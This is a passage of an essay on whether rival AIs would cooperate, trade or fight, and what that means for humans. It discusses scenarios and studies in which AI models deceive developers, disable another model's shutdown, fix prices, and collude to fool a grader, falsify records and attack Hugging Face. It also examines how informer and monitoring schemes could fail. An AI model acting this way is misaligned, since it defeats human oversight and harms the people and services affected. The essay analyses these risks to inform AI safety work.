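To see what AIs might gain from an agreement, suppose two of them are competing for 50 units of energy and 50 units of metal. The first wants to run computations and values each unit of energy at 2 and each unit of metal at 1. The second wants to build things and values each unit of energy at 1 and each unit of metal at 2. Each has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the energy and metal.

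| What they do | Value to each AI |
|---|---|
| Fight | 60 on average |
| Split the energy and the metal equally | 75 |
| Build a successor that gives equal weight to both goals | 100 |

The successor does best because it uses all the energy for the first AI's goal and all the metal for the second's. More generally, if the two AIs have the same beliefs, any deal that can't be improved for one without hurting the other is equivalent to maximising some weighted sum of their goals. Critch showed in 2017 that if their beliefs differ, an efficient successor gives more weight over time to the AI whose beliefs predicted events better, so the deal is partly a bet on whose beliefs are more accurate.

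The successor in this example uses all 100 units, and none of them go to humans. The AIs could mathematically add a third goal with some weight on human interests, but they would need a reason to do it, such as something valuable that humans could withhold or an aligned AI among the parties.

### Getting a human into the deal

An aligned AI could read the other AIs' code and negotiate on humans' behalf, so humans might not need to understand superintelligences themselves. This would make even one aligned AI very useful. But the other AIs would want to know that it would keep its promises even if its humans later changed their minds. People might therefore have to give up the power to overrule their own representative, which would be alarming unless they were sure it was aligned. A misaligned representative would just be another superintelligence in the talks that didn't represent them.

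People also make many agreements with strangers whose minds they can't read. They pay deposits, exchange goods in stages and avoid anyone with a bad reputation. An AI that wanted a mine could pay the owner half before the owner left. Yudkowsky's point 34 is therefore a reason to think that humans couldn't join one type of agreement, though they might still be able to make others. But deposits and reputation work best when both sides expect to need each other again, and superintelligences might soon stop needing humans.

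### Whether AIs could verify each other

The theorems assume that each program can read the other's code and that the code it reads is the code that will run. These assumptions are easy to meet for ten-line programs in a tournament but hard for superintelligences in rival data centres.

Present AIs are neural networks of billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can prove much about how one will behave from those numbers. Superintelligences might understand each other's networks much better than we do, but they might still be unable to prove how a system as complex as themselves would behave. Perhaps they wouldn't need a proof. If an AI was 95% sure that the other would respect the border, and thought that the other would reliably detect a plan to raid and raid in return, it would expect 2.85 from respecting the border and 1 from raiding. The second condition matters most, because an AI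 whose choice had no effect on the other's would still do better by raiding.

Verifying that the code an AI shows is the code it runs is a separate problem. An AI could show its rival a peaceful program and run a different one. To prevent this, the two could build their successor together in a factory that both guard, and inspect every chip. Even then, one might keep a hidden copy of itself elsewhere. If that copy had 1% of the world's computing power and the successor had the other 99%, it may not matter much, but it could matter a great deal if attacking is much easier than defending. Agreements between AIs would therefore be safest when defending is easier, a condition that also helps many AIs survive.

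To build a joint successor, the AIs would also have to solve an alignment problem of their own. *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a similar problem within a single company. Its Agent-4, which is working against its developers, must create a more capable Agent-5 that is loyal to Agent-4. It has the equivalent of 300,000 superhuman researchers working on this, but doesn't know which of its many drives are its real goals. It leaves most questions about its goals open and gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

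*AI 2027 Response* objects that Agent-4 might be reluctant to build Agent-5 without strong guarantees of Agent-5's loyalty, and might even sabotage the work to avoid being replaced. I expect two rival AIs would be more reluctant, since each would have to trust a successor that the other had helped design.

If AIs did learn to build reliable successors, people might be able to use the same methods. Agent-4 gives its developers confusing explanations of its research because clear ones might help them align it. If AIs can merge their goals, somebody has solved alignment, though perhaps only the AIs know how.

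### Deals behind a treaty

Holden Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power would help humans if the AIs coordinated. His Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* considers AIs only about as capable as skilled people. In its example, training the first such AI takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computers that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year. If AIs everywhere acted together, the outcome would depend on their total number and resources compared with those of humans, not on how many companies owned them.

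Karnofsky assumes that AIs would coordinate, without arguing for it. A footnote only mentions that they would have many ways to communicate, such as emailing each other. People who hope for a balance of power doubt this assumption, so Karnofsky's reply won't persuade them by itself. But his comparison with revolutions is useful. Rebels mostly avoid hopeless attacks until they see a chance to act together, so years of good behaviour by AIs would be weak evidence that they wouldn't later act together against humans.

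*AI 2027* illustrates such a deal. In one of its two endings, American and Chinese AIs help their governments negotiate a peace agreement, and the two countries build a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. But the real agreement is between the two AIs, and Consensus-1 inherits goals from both of them and none from the humans. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. *AI 2027 Response* finds this cooperation implausible because the American AI is much stronger and the negotiations would be difficult. The stronger AI might prefer to wait until it could win outright, but if a war would be damaging or its rival could warn the humans, it might do better to give the rival some of what it wants.

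*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario by the AI Futures Project, has more rivals. In it, Agent-4 lets Chinese spies steal a copy of itself, and the copy joins forces with the leading Chinese AI. They combine hundreds of thousands of copies into one interdependent organisation so that neither can easily betray the other, without either proving anything about the other's code. Companies have merged and royal families have intermarried for the same purpose, with mixed results.

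### Whether rivals would inform on each other

In the same scenario, one AI also detects another's misalignment, which is the main hope of people who want AIs to check one another. The American government orders Agent-4 and a competitor's AI, Elara-3, to test each other's alignment. Elara-3 correctly becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is working against humans. But Agent-4 has altered its own records, and it draws attention to everything suspicious that Elara-3 has done. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president has Agent-4 shut down anyway, but by then its copy is in China.

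Dictators have long relied on informers. A regime may keep several security services that watch one another, so that an officer who suggests a coup risks arrest even if every other officer hates the dictator. Humans could try to have AIs they don't trust report on one another in the same way. Suppose a plot needs 20 AIs, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If these chances are independent, the plot has a 12% chance of staying secret. That chance rises to 73% if the plot needs only three AIs, and to 90% if the 20 are copies of one model that all make the same choice.

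This plan could fail if AIs can read each other's code. An officer can't be sure that a colleague won't report him for suggesting a coup, but an AI might be able to establish that another AI won't report it. In Yudkowsky's example, the designer doesn't have to approach the checker, because the design itself contains the offer. Informers are therefore most useful when AIs struggle to verify each other. Constant checking would also slow the AIs down, much as guarding against coups often leaves regimes with weaker armies. A company or country in a race might decide to go without it.

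The engineer Eric Drexler thinks that people can prevent collusion by choosing the conditions in which AIs work. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that collusion gets harder as AIs differ more in their abilities, knowledge and roles, and when they can't communicate freely or don't expect to meet again. To check a design made by one AI, humans could use several others that had different training, kept no memory of earlier designs and earned rewards for finding real flaws. The AI that made the design would have to persuade all of them to collude while knowing little about them.

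Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree partly about what these AIs would want. A checker that cares only about its current task wouldn't want half of the universe, so the designer couldn't bribe it with that. If every capable AI develops long-term goals, the bribe could be worth far more to the checker than any reward humans can offer, and even a small chance of success would make it attractive. Drexler's plan also depends on humans keeping the AIs diverse and separate, which requires discipline from developers as well as good engineering.

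Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, defends a more political version of a plural world. In a conversation with a critic who goes by plex, published in 2025, Tang proposes local AIs that each look after one community and have no goals beyond that. Communities would first learn to govern current systems, such as the algorithms that recommend videos, and use them to get better at cooperating. They would move on to more powerful AIs only once that worked. Tang compares the result to a cell that absorbed a smaller organism, which survives inside it as a useful part.

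Plex thinks that humans would become unnecessary, and that AIs that used fewer resources to look after people would gradually outcompete the others. If a rule required AIs to keep humans around, they would, in Plex's view, do so with the fewest resources that satisfied it. Tang agrees that this could happen if nobody could punish the AIs that broke the rules. They disagree about whether the main players could enforce limits. Tang points to the Montreal Protocol, which made companies replace chemicals that damaged the ozone layer before good alternatives were ready. Plex replies that those chemicals were worth much less than AI without limits would be, and that hiding a breach is easier than detecting one.

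By the end, both want some stable system at the top that stops the worst behaviour and otherwise leaves everyone free to live as they like. Both would also count it as a success if humanity became coordinated enough to notice that the next step was unsafe and not take it. But an enforceable agreement of that kind could be what Bostrom calls a singleton, so the safest world with many AIs might still have a single highest authority.

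### Experiments with present models

AI models already cooperate in ways that nobody asked for. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter, Crispino and colleagues gave seven models tasks that could lead to another model being shut down. They told each model about its past dealings with the other but never asked it to protect the other. Some models gave false answers or disabled the shutdown. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled it about 15% of the time if the other model had been uncooperative, and almost always if it had been cooperative. The models may have been imitating human loyalty from their training data, but disabling a shutdown has the same effect whatever the reason.

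In a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs, several models ran competing vending machines in a simulation, with instructions to do whatever it took to make money. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three competitors to fix prices, at $2.50 for most items and $3 for water. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers, and sold chocolate bars to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at a 75% markup when GPT-5.2 ran short of stock. Models from different companies can evidently collude against customers even as they cheat each other. No real money was at stake, though, and a price agreement among four sellers requires far less trust than a plot to overthrow humans.

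### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

The largest known case of unauthorised cooperation between AIs happened by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research examined the records with OpenAI's permission. They describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

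Many of the agents had tasks that they couldn't complete in the intended way, a problem that the test's creators estimate affects 30 to 40% of its tasks. These agents looked for a way to cheat, and some found the shared message board that another agent had started. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By July 13, five days after the first message, the total was over 70,000 messages and files.

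The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating, and they organised large research projects to fool it. One agent became an important coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator.

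The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted answers or records of other attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group, though an agent could have more than one motive. More than 90% of the 533 agents using the board around that time joined the attack.

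Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the others learn about the grader. When one agent tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, another pressed it to keep its promise because the result could help hundreds of others. The first agent seems to have gone ahead. The volunteers often gave up less than it appears, because several had little time left or thought they had already spoiled their own chances.

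The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting humans, and none that did. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting humans, the chance of none doing so would have been about 6 in a million. Either each agent's chance was far below 1%, or the agents' choices were strongly correlated. Some agents noted that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no obvious way to do it, but none looked for a way. Nobody had offered them a reward for informing, as dictators do, so this wasn't a fair test of that method.

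A few agents acted on ethical concerns. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the group for permission to email a real researcher and request access to some data, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be manipulative. The rule protected the researcher, but the agents made and enforced it among themselves, and the researcher had no say. Other agents took their concerns to the message board as if it were the proper authority.

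The agents cooperated on a large scale without the elaborate verification in Yudkowsky's argument. They couldn't read each other's code, and for several days they couldn't be sure who had sent a message. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to use cryptographic signatures. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A signature shows that two messages came from the same sender, not that the sender is honest, and at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. The agents also cooperated despite overwriting each other's work, and despite one agent allowing only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan.

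The investigation had some of the weaknesses you would expect when humans need AIs to watch AIs. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have noticed any. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of their records while testing ways to fool the grader.

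Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, considers the incident a major warning. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra places it more than halfway between the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier and a full AI takeover. Cotra expects that within another six months, leading agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden group of copies inside an AI company. One reader of the post suggested more simply that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and found cooperation useful. This fits most of the stated motives but explains the sacrifices less well. Training may explain some of the sacrifices. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain situations, so they might have treated requests on the board as instructions.

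### From copies to rivals

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models came from OpenAI, and all the agents were taking the same test. They had similar training and knew a lot about each other's situation from the start. A copy that decided to cooperate also had good reason to expect other copies to decide the same way, and that expectation partly replaces the proofs that FairBot relies on.

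The agents' interests hardly conflicted either. They weren't in a prisoner's dilemma, since an agent that learned how to fool the grader could tell the others without lowering its own score. Two superintelligences that each want all of the world's energy would find it much harder to cooperate, because whatever one gets, the other loses.

But rival AIs would share some interests. A method for avoiding human oversight could be useful both to an AI that wants to prove theorems and to one that wants to build factories, and either might lose little by sharing it. The incident is therefore better evidence that AIs would help each other escape control than that they could agree on how to divide the world afterwards. They could conceivably cooperate to escape and then fight over the division.

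The incident is also evidence about only part of Drexler's proposal. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, and the separation failed, which shows that isolation is hard to maintain even against agents well short of superintelligence. The incident provides almost no evidence about the effects of diversity, because the agents were so similar. The models in the vending-machine contest were more diverse, and they both colluded with and exploited each other.

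In practice, AIs will meet both copies of themselves and unrelated AIs. Bariach and Law argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026) that individually aligned agents may still behave badly as a group, and that no environment will contain only aligned agents. They compare this to a fishing fleet in which 90 boats turn back to avoid harming whales and 10 carry on. The 10 return with a catch, and more boats may follow them next time. Bariach and Law propose putting as much effort into the rules and incentives that govern how agents interact as into the agents themselves.

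If humans hope that AIs will inform on each other, the number of different models matters more than the number of agents. A million agents from three companies may include only three potential informers, or fewer if the companies train their models in similar ways. A useful experiment would repeat the conditions of July 2026 in a secure setting with models from several developers, give the models conflicting goals, and offer them a simple way to report a plot and a good reward for doing so. If almost all the models still kept quiet, it would be much harder to believe that rivalry between AIs would protect humans.

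## Whether trade and law would protect humans

Humans might not need AIs to inform on one another if all AIs relied on the same courts. Bank staff don't empty the account of a pensioner who lives on her savings, even though she does nothing for them and few of them care about her. Robin Hanson thinks humans could live among superintelligences on much the same terms.

### Living on savings

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson imagines people who have to leave their country and choose another. They would want work, cheap goods and safety from thieves. They wouldn't look for a place where everyone was short, stupid and sickly, or choose one from a survey of its values. People choosing a place to retire would care less about work but just as much about thieves. Hanson thinks humans among far more capable AIs would be like these retirees. They would have few skills to sell, so they would mostly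 need neighbours who respected their property.

The argument depends on AIs keeping the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves. Robbing humans would then weaken the contracts and property rights that AIs need to deal with each other, so AIs would be reluctant to do it.

Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* discusses the horses that cars replaced, most of which could no longer earn their keep. Unlike horses, people can save. Over 30 years, a $20,000 investment would grow to about $86,000 at 5% a year, or to about $4.7 million if an economy full of AIs paid 20%. Hanson concludes that modest savings could support many descendants if property rights stay secure. People who never had any savings would need support from someone else's.

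Hanson admits that rich neighbours can outbid you for things in limited supply, such as houses with a sea view. This problem gets worse the more their tastes resemble yours, so AIs that wanted land and sunlight would be a bigger problem than AIs with no interest in the sea.

Hanson would also use contracts to influence what later AIs are like. The philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal in which we could prove that AIs will always keep certain benign values and pass them on to their successors. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson argues that it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties. But the younger generation would eventually run the courts that enforce those contracts.

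### Why robbing humans might worry other AIs

Hanson said little about why powerful AIs would obey the law. The LessWrong post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* offers an explanation. Its author at first found Hanson's claim unlikely but later partly accepted it.

Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. The post describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack, so that a gang stronger than its victim is still weaker than everyone else combined. To get away with robbery, the gang would have to win over those who hold most of the world's power. Each attempt to recruit them is risky, because those who hear of the plan may be punished just for keeping quiet about it.

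Precedent also gives a majority a reason not to rob a minority. After one robbery, everybody expects the next to be easier, and many members of the first majority could end up in the next minority.

Suppose that 100 equally powerful AIs own 98% of the world's wealth and humans own 2%. If the AIs seized the human share and split it equally, each would go from owning 0.98% to 1%. Even an AI that didn't care about humans would lose on average if the seizure added more than a 2% chance that the other AIs later took everything it had. If humans owned only 0.1%, an added risk of just over 0.1% would be enough to deter the seizure.

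But the example assumes there are many AIs. As the post notes, three agents that together match the power of everyone else can organise a takeover much more easily than millions can. A hundred AIs might also be copies of three or four models, which could make them act like three or four agents.

The main danger in the post is an obvious dividing line between AIs and humans. An AI considering robbing "everyone who isn't an AI" can guess that other AIs see the same line and will stay on its side of it, so it doesn't need a risky conspiracy. The line also weakens the precedent, because a robbery that stops at an obvious boundary gives AIs little evidence about who might be robbed next. If the added risk in the example were 0.1% instead of 2%, the gain from robbing the humans would outweigh it. The post recommends a wide variety of robots and human-machine hybrids, with plenty of trade and friendship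 between them, and warns against separate laws for separate groups. Hanson also wants humans and AIs to live intermingled under shared institutions.

It is hard to know how much of our present safety comes from law, because most people would feel bad about robbing their neighbours anyway. The post suggests looking at groups that many people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals or hated minorities. Its author thinks these groups usually fare much better than they would without law, but hasn't looked into it extensively.

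*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) includes a discouraging case from Portugal, quoted from the historian Pieter Emmer. The Inquisition there pursued rich merchants whom it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. It took everything its victims owned and spent the money on finding more victims. Foreigners who had lent to an imprisoned merchant couldn't get their money back, so they became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. Robbing one group did frighten others, as Hanson's argument requires. But the Inquisition kept the money while the whole country lost the trade, and according to Emmer, the king and nobility could do little to stop it.

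### Letting new minds join

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future* by Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Duettmann, describes civilisation as an existing superintelligence because it combines the knowledge of people who each know very little. The chapter argues that civilisation is roughly aligned with humans because it increasingly works through voluntary dealings, which people enter only if they expect to be better off by their own standards. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann would rather extend this system to AIs than try to build one AI with the right values. In their view, an AI that craves resources does no harm if it can get them only by offering people something they want.

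The chapter compares this with the US Constitution, whose designers gave each institution limited powers and set the institutions against one another rather than rely on finding virtuous officials. They accepted slower government in return for a lower risk of tyranny. For individual AIs, the chapter recommends combining safeguards that could each fail alone, such as inspecting an AI's workings, restricting what it can do, rewarding it for cooperating and monitoring the results.

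The chapter also describes how this system could fail. It works only if each participant is small compared with the rest, because an AI almost as large as everyone else combined has little reason to ask for anyone's consent. AIs that can bind themselves to promises might cooperate better with each other than with humans. AIs might also lie better than people, who are easier to trust because they blush and feel shame. In one study the chapter describes, researchers gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft that it wasn't allowed to reveal. When asked about the shares, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI understood the hint.

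One reader of the chapter objected that voluntary interaction has been great for humans but not for orangutans. Orangutans are good at some things that humans aren't, but they contribute nothing to the human economy, and humans take what they want from them. The chapter's explanation for how badly humans treat animals is that no voluntary system covers dealings between species. Unlike orangutans, humans have a chance to set up such a system before superintelligent AIs arrive.

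Unlike orangutans, people can own a forest, sign a lease and sue a logging company. But once AIs run the economy, these abilities will help only if the AIs cooperate, and orangutans struggle partly because they have nothing to offer that would make humans cooperate with them.

The same reader also pointed out that people regularly agree to things that are bad for them. A superintelligence could probably find an offer that most landowners would accept and most of them would later regret, without breaking any rule about consent. To forbid such offers, lawmakers would have to say which trades are good for people. That is a large part of the alignment problem, which relying on consent was supposed to let us avoid.

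### A game in which peace pays

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, which treats an AI as its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, and the law lets it delete or retrain the first. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first. They model this as a game in which "attacking" includes switching AIs off. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size.

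| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so both sides attack and get 1,000.

An obvious remedy is to forbid people from deleting AIs. Humans could still put the AIs to work but would have to leave them part of the 5,000 that a one-sided attack is worth. An AI would obey only if it got more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and humans would choose this arrangement only if they kept more than the 3,000 they get from leaving AIs alone. Giving the AIs 1,500 and humans 3,500 would satisfy both. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, no split would satisfy both, even though the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the protection later, since they would give something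 up every day they kept it.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs basic rights that companies have, such as the rights to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. An AI could then agree to design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Courts could enforce that contract, but they couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because no court would be left to hear the case. In the model, each such exchange is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all future exchanges. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001 from trade, which is more than it would gain from a successful surprise attack.

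| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs trade | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

If one side trades, the other now does best by trading too. But a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking, so war remains possible even when both would prefer peace. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Under the proposal, humans would grant the rights early, before any AI is dangerous. By giving up some profit from AIs they could easily control, humans would show that they meant to trade.

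In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues similarly that an AI with wages and investments would lose from a revolution, because a revolution would threaten the system in which the AI holds its wealth. An AI that wanted paperclips, for example, could earn money by working and buy them.

There is evidence that trade discourages violence between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But in all these cases, people were trading with others of roughly equal ability, who were likely to remain useful to them.

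### When the trading might end

If an AI values later gains much less than earlier ones, even an endless series of exchanges may not be enough. Salib and Goldstein ignore this discounting and write that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. If each exchange is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/d today, which is more than 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. With one exchange a day, that allows a discount of about 20% a year. A patient AI would easily pass this test. But a 0.06% daily chance that humans stop being useful has the same effect as a 0.06% daily discount, so an AI that expected to stop needing humans within three years would probably fail.

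The article's appendix works through a game of three rounds and oddly assumes that an AI that attacks ends up with 10 in total, whether it attacks at the start or after two rounds of trade. Each round of trade is worth 4, so trading three times brings 12, which is more than attacking brings. If the AI could keep the 8 it had earned from two rounds and add the 10, it would have 18 and would attack in the last round. Humans who expected this would want to attack earlier. The article says elsewhere that trade keeps the peace only if neither side knows when trade will end, but AIs that watched human labour lose its value would have a fairly good idea of when that would be.

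The game also treats all AIs as one player and all humans as another, so its argument for peace doesn't depend on there being many AIs. Having several AIs might help if those with profitable human partners defended those partners against the other AIs, but it might hurt if one AI's attack provoked humans into attacking all AIs.

The paper limits its argument to AIs of moderate power, strong enough to threaten humanity but weak enough to lose something in a war. An AI that was certain to win without losses would have no reason to settle. If the first AIs considered for rights were already that strong, the paper says, "We are dead either way." But it also says that a superintelligence might still need something from humans.

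Rights could also help a moderately powerful AI become stronger, because it could invest its earnings in computing power or weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights the war would probably come anyway, and sooner. They would attach duties to the rights. For example, AIs couldn't improve themselves without human oversight and might have to keep records of how they used their computers. AIs would have no right to copy themselves freely or keep their affairs private. Humans might also build a system that would cripple advanced chip production if AIs attacked, which would hurt AIs much more than people.

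These precautions look sensible for early AIs, but they fit poorly with Hanson's advice. A legal code with separate rules for humans and AIs makes the distinction that Hanson wants to blur. That distinction protects humans while they enforce the code, but if AIs later take over the courts, they will inherit a system that already treats humans and AIs differently.

### What comparative advantage promises

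Whether AIs would keep trading with humans depends on what humans could still sell. The standard argument that an AI better than humans at everything would still have reason to buy from them is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making every product. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the principle with two imaginary countries, then argues that it won't protect humans.

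| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, making them takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50. Freedonia is faster at making both, but in the time it takes to make one hot dog, it could make 2.25 buns. Sylvania could make only 1.5, so it gives up fewer buns for each hot dog.

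Freedonia can therefore spend 25 hours making 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, while Sylvania spends 45 hours making 45 hot dogs. Freedonia then swaps 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries end up with the food they wanted, and Freedonia saves an hour of work while Sylvania saves five.

Salib and Goldstein apply this to an AI that wants to find prime numbers and is better than humans at everything, including repairing its own computers. If it is short of chips, any chip it uses to steer a repair robot can't be used to find primes. It might do better to hire people for the repairs and pay them with a vaccine formula. The better it gets at finding primes, the more it loses by diverting a chip, so greater intelligence wouldn't by itself end the trade.

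The paper adds an important condition: keeping humans alive must not use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy. If energy were the scarce resource, the paper argues, the AI would have a strong incentive to seize it all and "let humans starve in the dark."

They suggest that a powerful AI might get around this by inventing fusion reactors, which would make chips the scarce resource again. But that shortage might not last either, because an AI with plenty of energy and too few chips would build chip factories until it ran short of energy, or of land for power stations. Ordinary trade theory takes the number of workers in each country as given, whereas an AI can make more workers whenever it has the materials to build them and the power to run them.

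### Who keeps the land

Suppose a plot of land and the sunlight that falls on it keep one person alive, and she does work worth 10 a year. The same plot could power AIs that produce 100 a year. As long as she is there, she and the AIs can both gain by trading. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that she will stay there, and an AI that controlled the plot would lose 90 a year by leaving her on it.

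Yudkowsky makes this point with horses, which were sent to glue factories when their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. He also mentions Native Americans. Their labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land, so trading with them and leaving them the land wasn't necessarily the most profitable policy.

Yudkowsky's main example is a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Earth receives about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light, so the superintelligence would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he is rich. You also can't get $77 by selling him an Oreo, even if he wants one, because he can buy one for less elsewhere. Humans could trade for their sunlight only if they produced more with it than the superintelligence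 could, by the superintelligence's own standards, and Yudkowsky thinks that would be rather odd.

I think this shows that trade wouldn't guarantee human safety, but it mostly doesn't affect Hanson's argument about law. Although Arnault won't give you $77, he can't take your garden just because he could make more money from it. He has to offer to buy it. If humans owned the sunlight that reaches Earth and AIs respected that, a superintelligence that wanted the sunlight would have to ask humans for it.

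Owning land would make a large difference. The woman on the plot could rent it to AIs for up to 100 a year, ten times what her work is worth. But if AIs would pay 100 for any plot that grows a person's food, a year's food would cost about 100 too. She could just afford that from the rent, but her neighbour, who owns nothing and earns 10, could not.

Secure property would therefore protect owners much better than workers. Competition for land also complicates Hanson's point about savings, because $4.7 million would buy plenty of food at today's prices but might not if AIs were bidding for farmland. Better technology could help by feeding people from much smaller plots.

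### A law that leaves humans out

The rent that would make human landowners rich would also give AIs a reason to steal their land. If an AI pays 60 a year to rent a plot that earns it 100, stealing the plot would save it 60 a year for as long as the AI operates. Whether it tries depends on what the other AIs would do.

Hanson's argument is most convincing if human and AI property are thoroughly mixed. If AIs lent money to humans, owned shares in the same companies and held long leases on human land, seizing human property would hurt the AIs with claims on it, just as seizing Portuguese merchants' property hurt the foreigners who had lent to them. Those AIs would have a reason to object even if they were sure that nobody would rob them next. People could start mixing property in this way while they still write the laws.

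Law might not be enough to protect humans if AIs have better ways to deal with each other. AIs that can read each other's code, or build a joint successor, may have little use for courts. Courts would then mainly handle dealings with humans, and AIs could abolish them without endangering peace among themselves. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 already treated their own message board, where no human had a say, as an authority.

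AIs could also take human property without breaking any law, by taxing it heavily or changing the rules about who may own land. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* counts changing the law to permit theft from one group as a breach of law in the sense that matters, but the victims would have nowhere to complain.

Salib and Goldstein discuss the same danger from the AIs' side. They think AIs might not need the vote to keep their property, because governments rarely tax resident foreigners or foreign companies so heavily that their property rights become worthless, since that would drive away useful business. If AIs governed and humans had no vote, this argument would reassure humans only while AIs still wanted their business. Retirees are less safe than working immigrants, because most of what they have to offer is wealth that somebody could take.

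If AIs kept to a shared law, humans could live very well on a tiny part of a huge economy. Hanson expects human savings to buy "a comfortable if not central place" from which to watch it all. But their property wouldn't give humans much say in what the AIs did with the rest of the world.

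## What war and competition between AIs would do to humans

Humans could lose everything because AIs fail to cooperate. The AIs might go to war, or compete so hard that none has resources to spare for people. This could happen even if the AIs didn't want humans dead and never agreed on how to treat them. In the same way, a farmer with a perfect title to her field can still lose it if two armies fight over the valley.

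### Why rational rivals might fight

War between clever opponents is puzzling because it destroys things they could have divided. Suppose two AIs both want a territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting over it. If they agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning, the first expects 50 from a war (60 minus 10) and the second expects 30 (40 minus 10). Both would prefer to avoid war and accept any deal that gives the first AI between 50 and 70 and the second AI the rest.

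James Fearon's two explanations for war, mentioned earlier with the Lag-Attack-Defense model, show how such a deal can fail. One is private information. If the first AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and the second thinks its own chance is 60%, they expect 60 and 50 from a war, which add up to 110, so no division of 100 satisfies both. Talking may not help. An AI that is confident because it has found a flaw in its rival's software can't prove this without revealing the flaw, which the rival would then fix.

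In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein thinks such failures are especially likely between humans and AIs of roughly human ability. People find it hard to measure what AIs can do and can't interpret how they work, and humans and AIs analyse information differently. Superintelligences might understand each other better, but they could still hide weapons from each other.

Fearon's other explanation is that nobody can enforce the deal, which matters most when power is shifting. Suppose the two AIs are equally strong this year, but next year one of them will have a 90% chance of winning a war, and all that matters is who holds the territory after that. If the declining AI fights now, it expects to get 40. If it waits, it can expect nothing from a war and at most 20 from a deal, because its rival could get 80 by fighting. Both would prefer to split the territory equally forever, but the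 declining AI attacks now because the rising AI will have reason to demand more next year, even if it promises an equal split.

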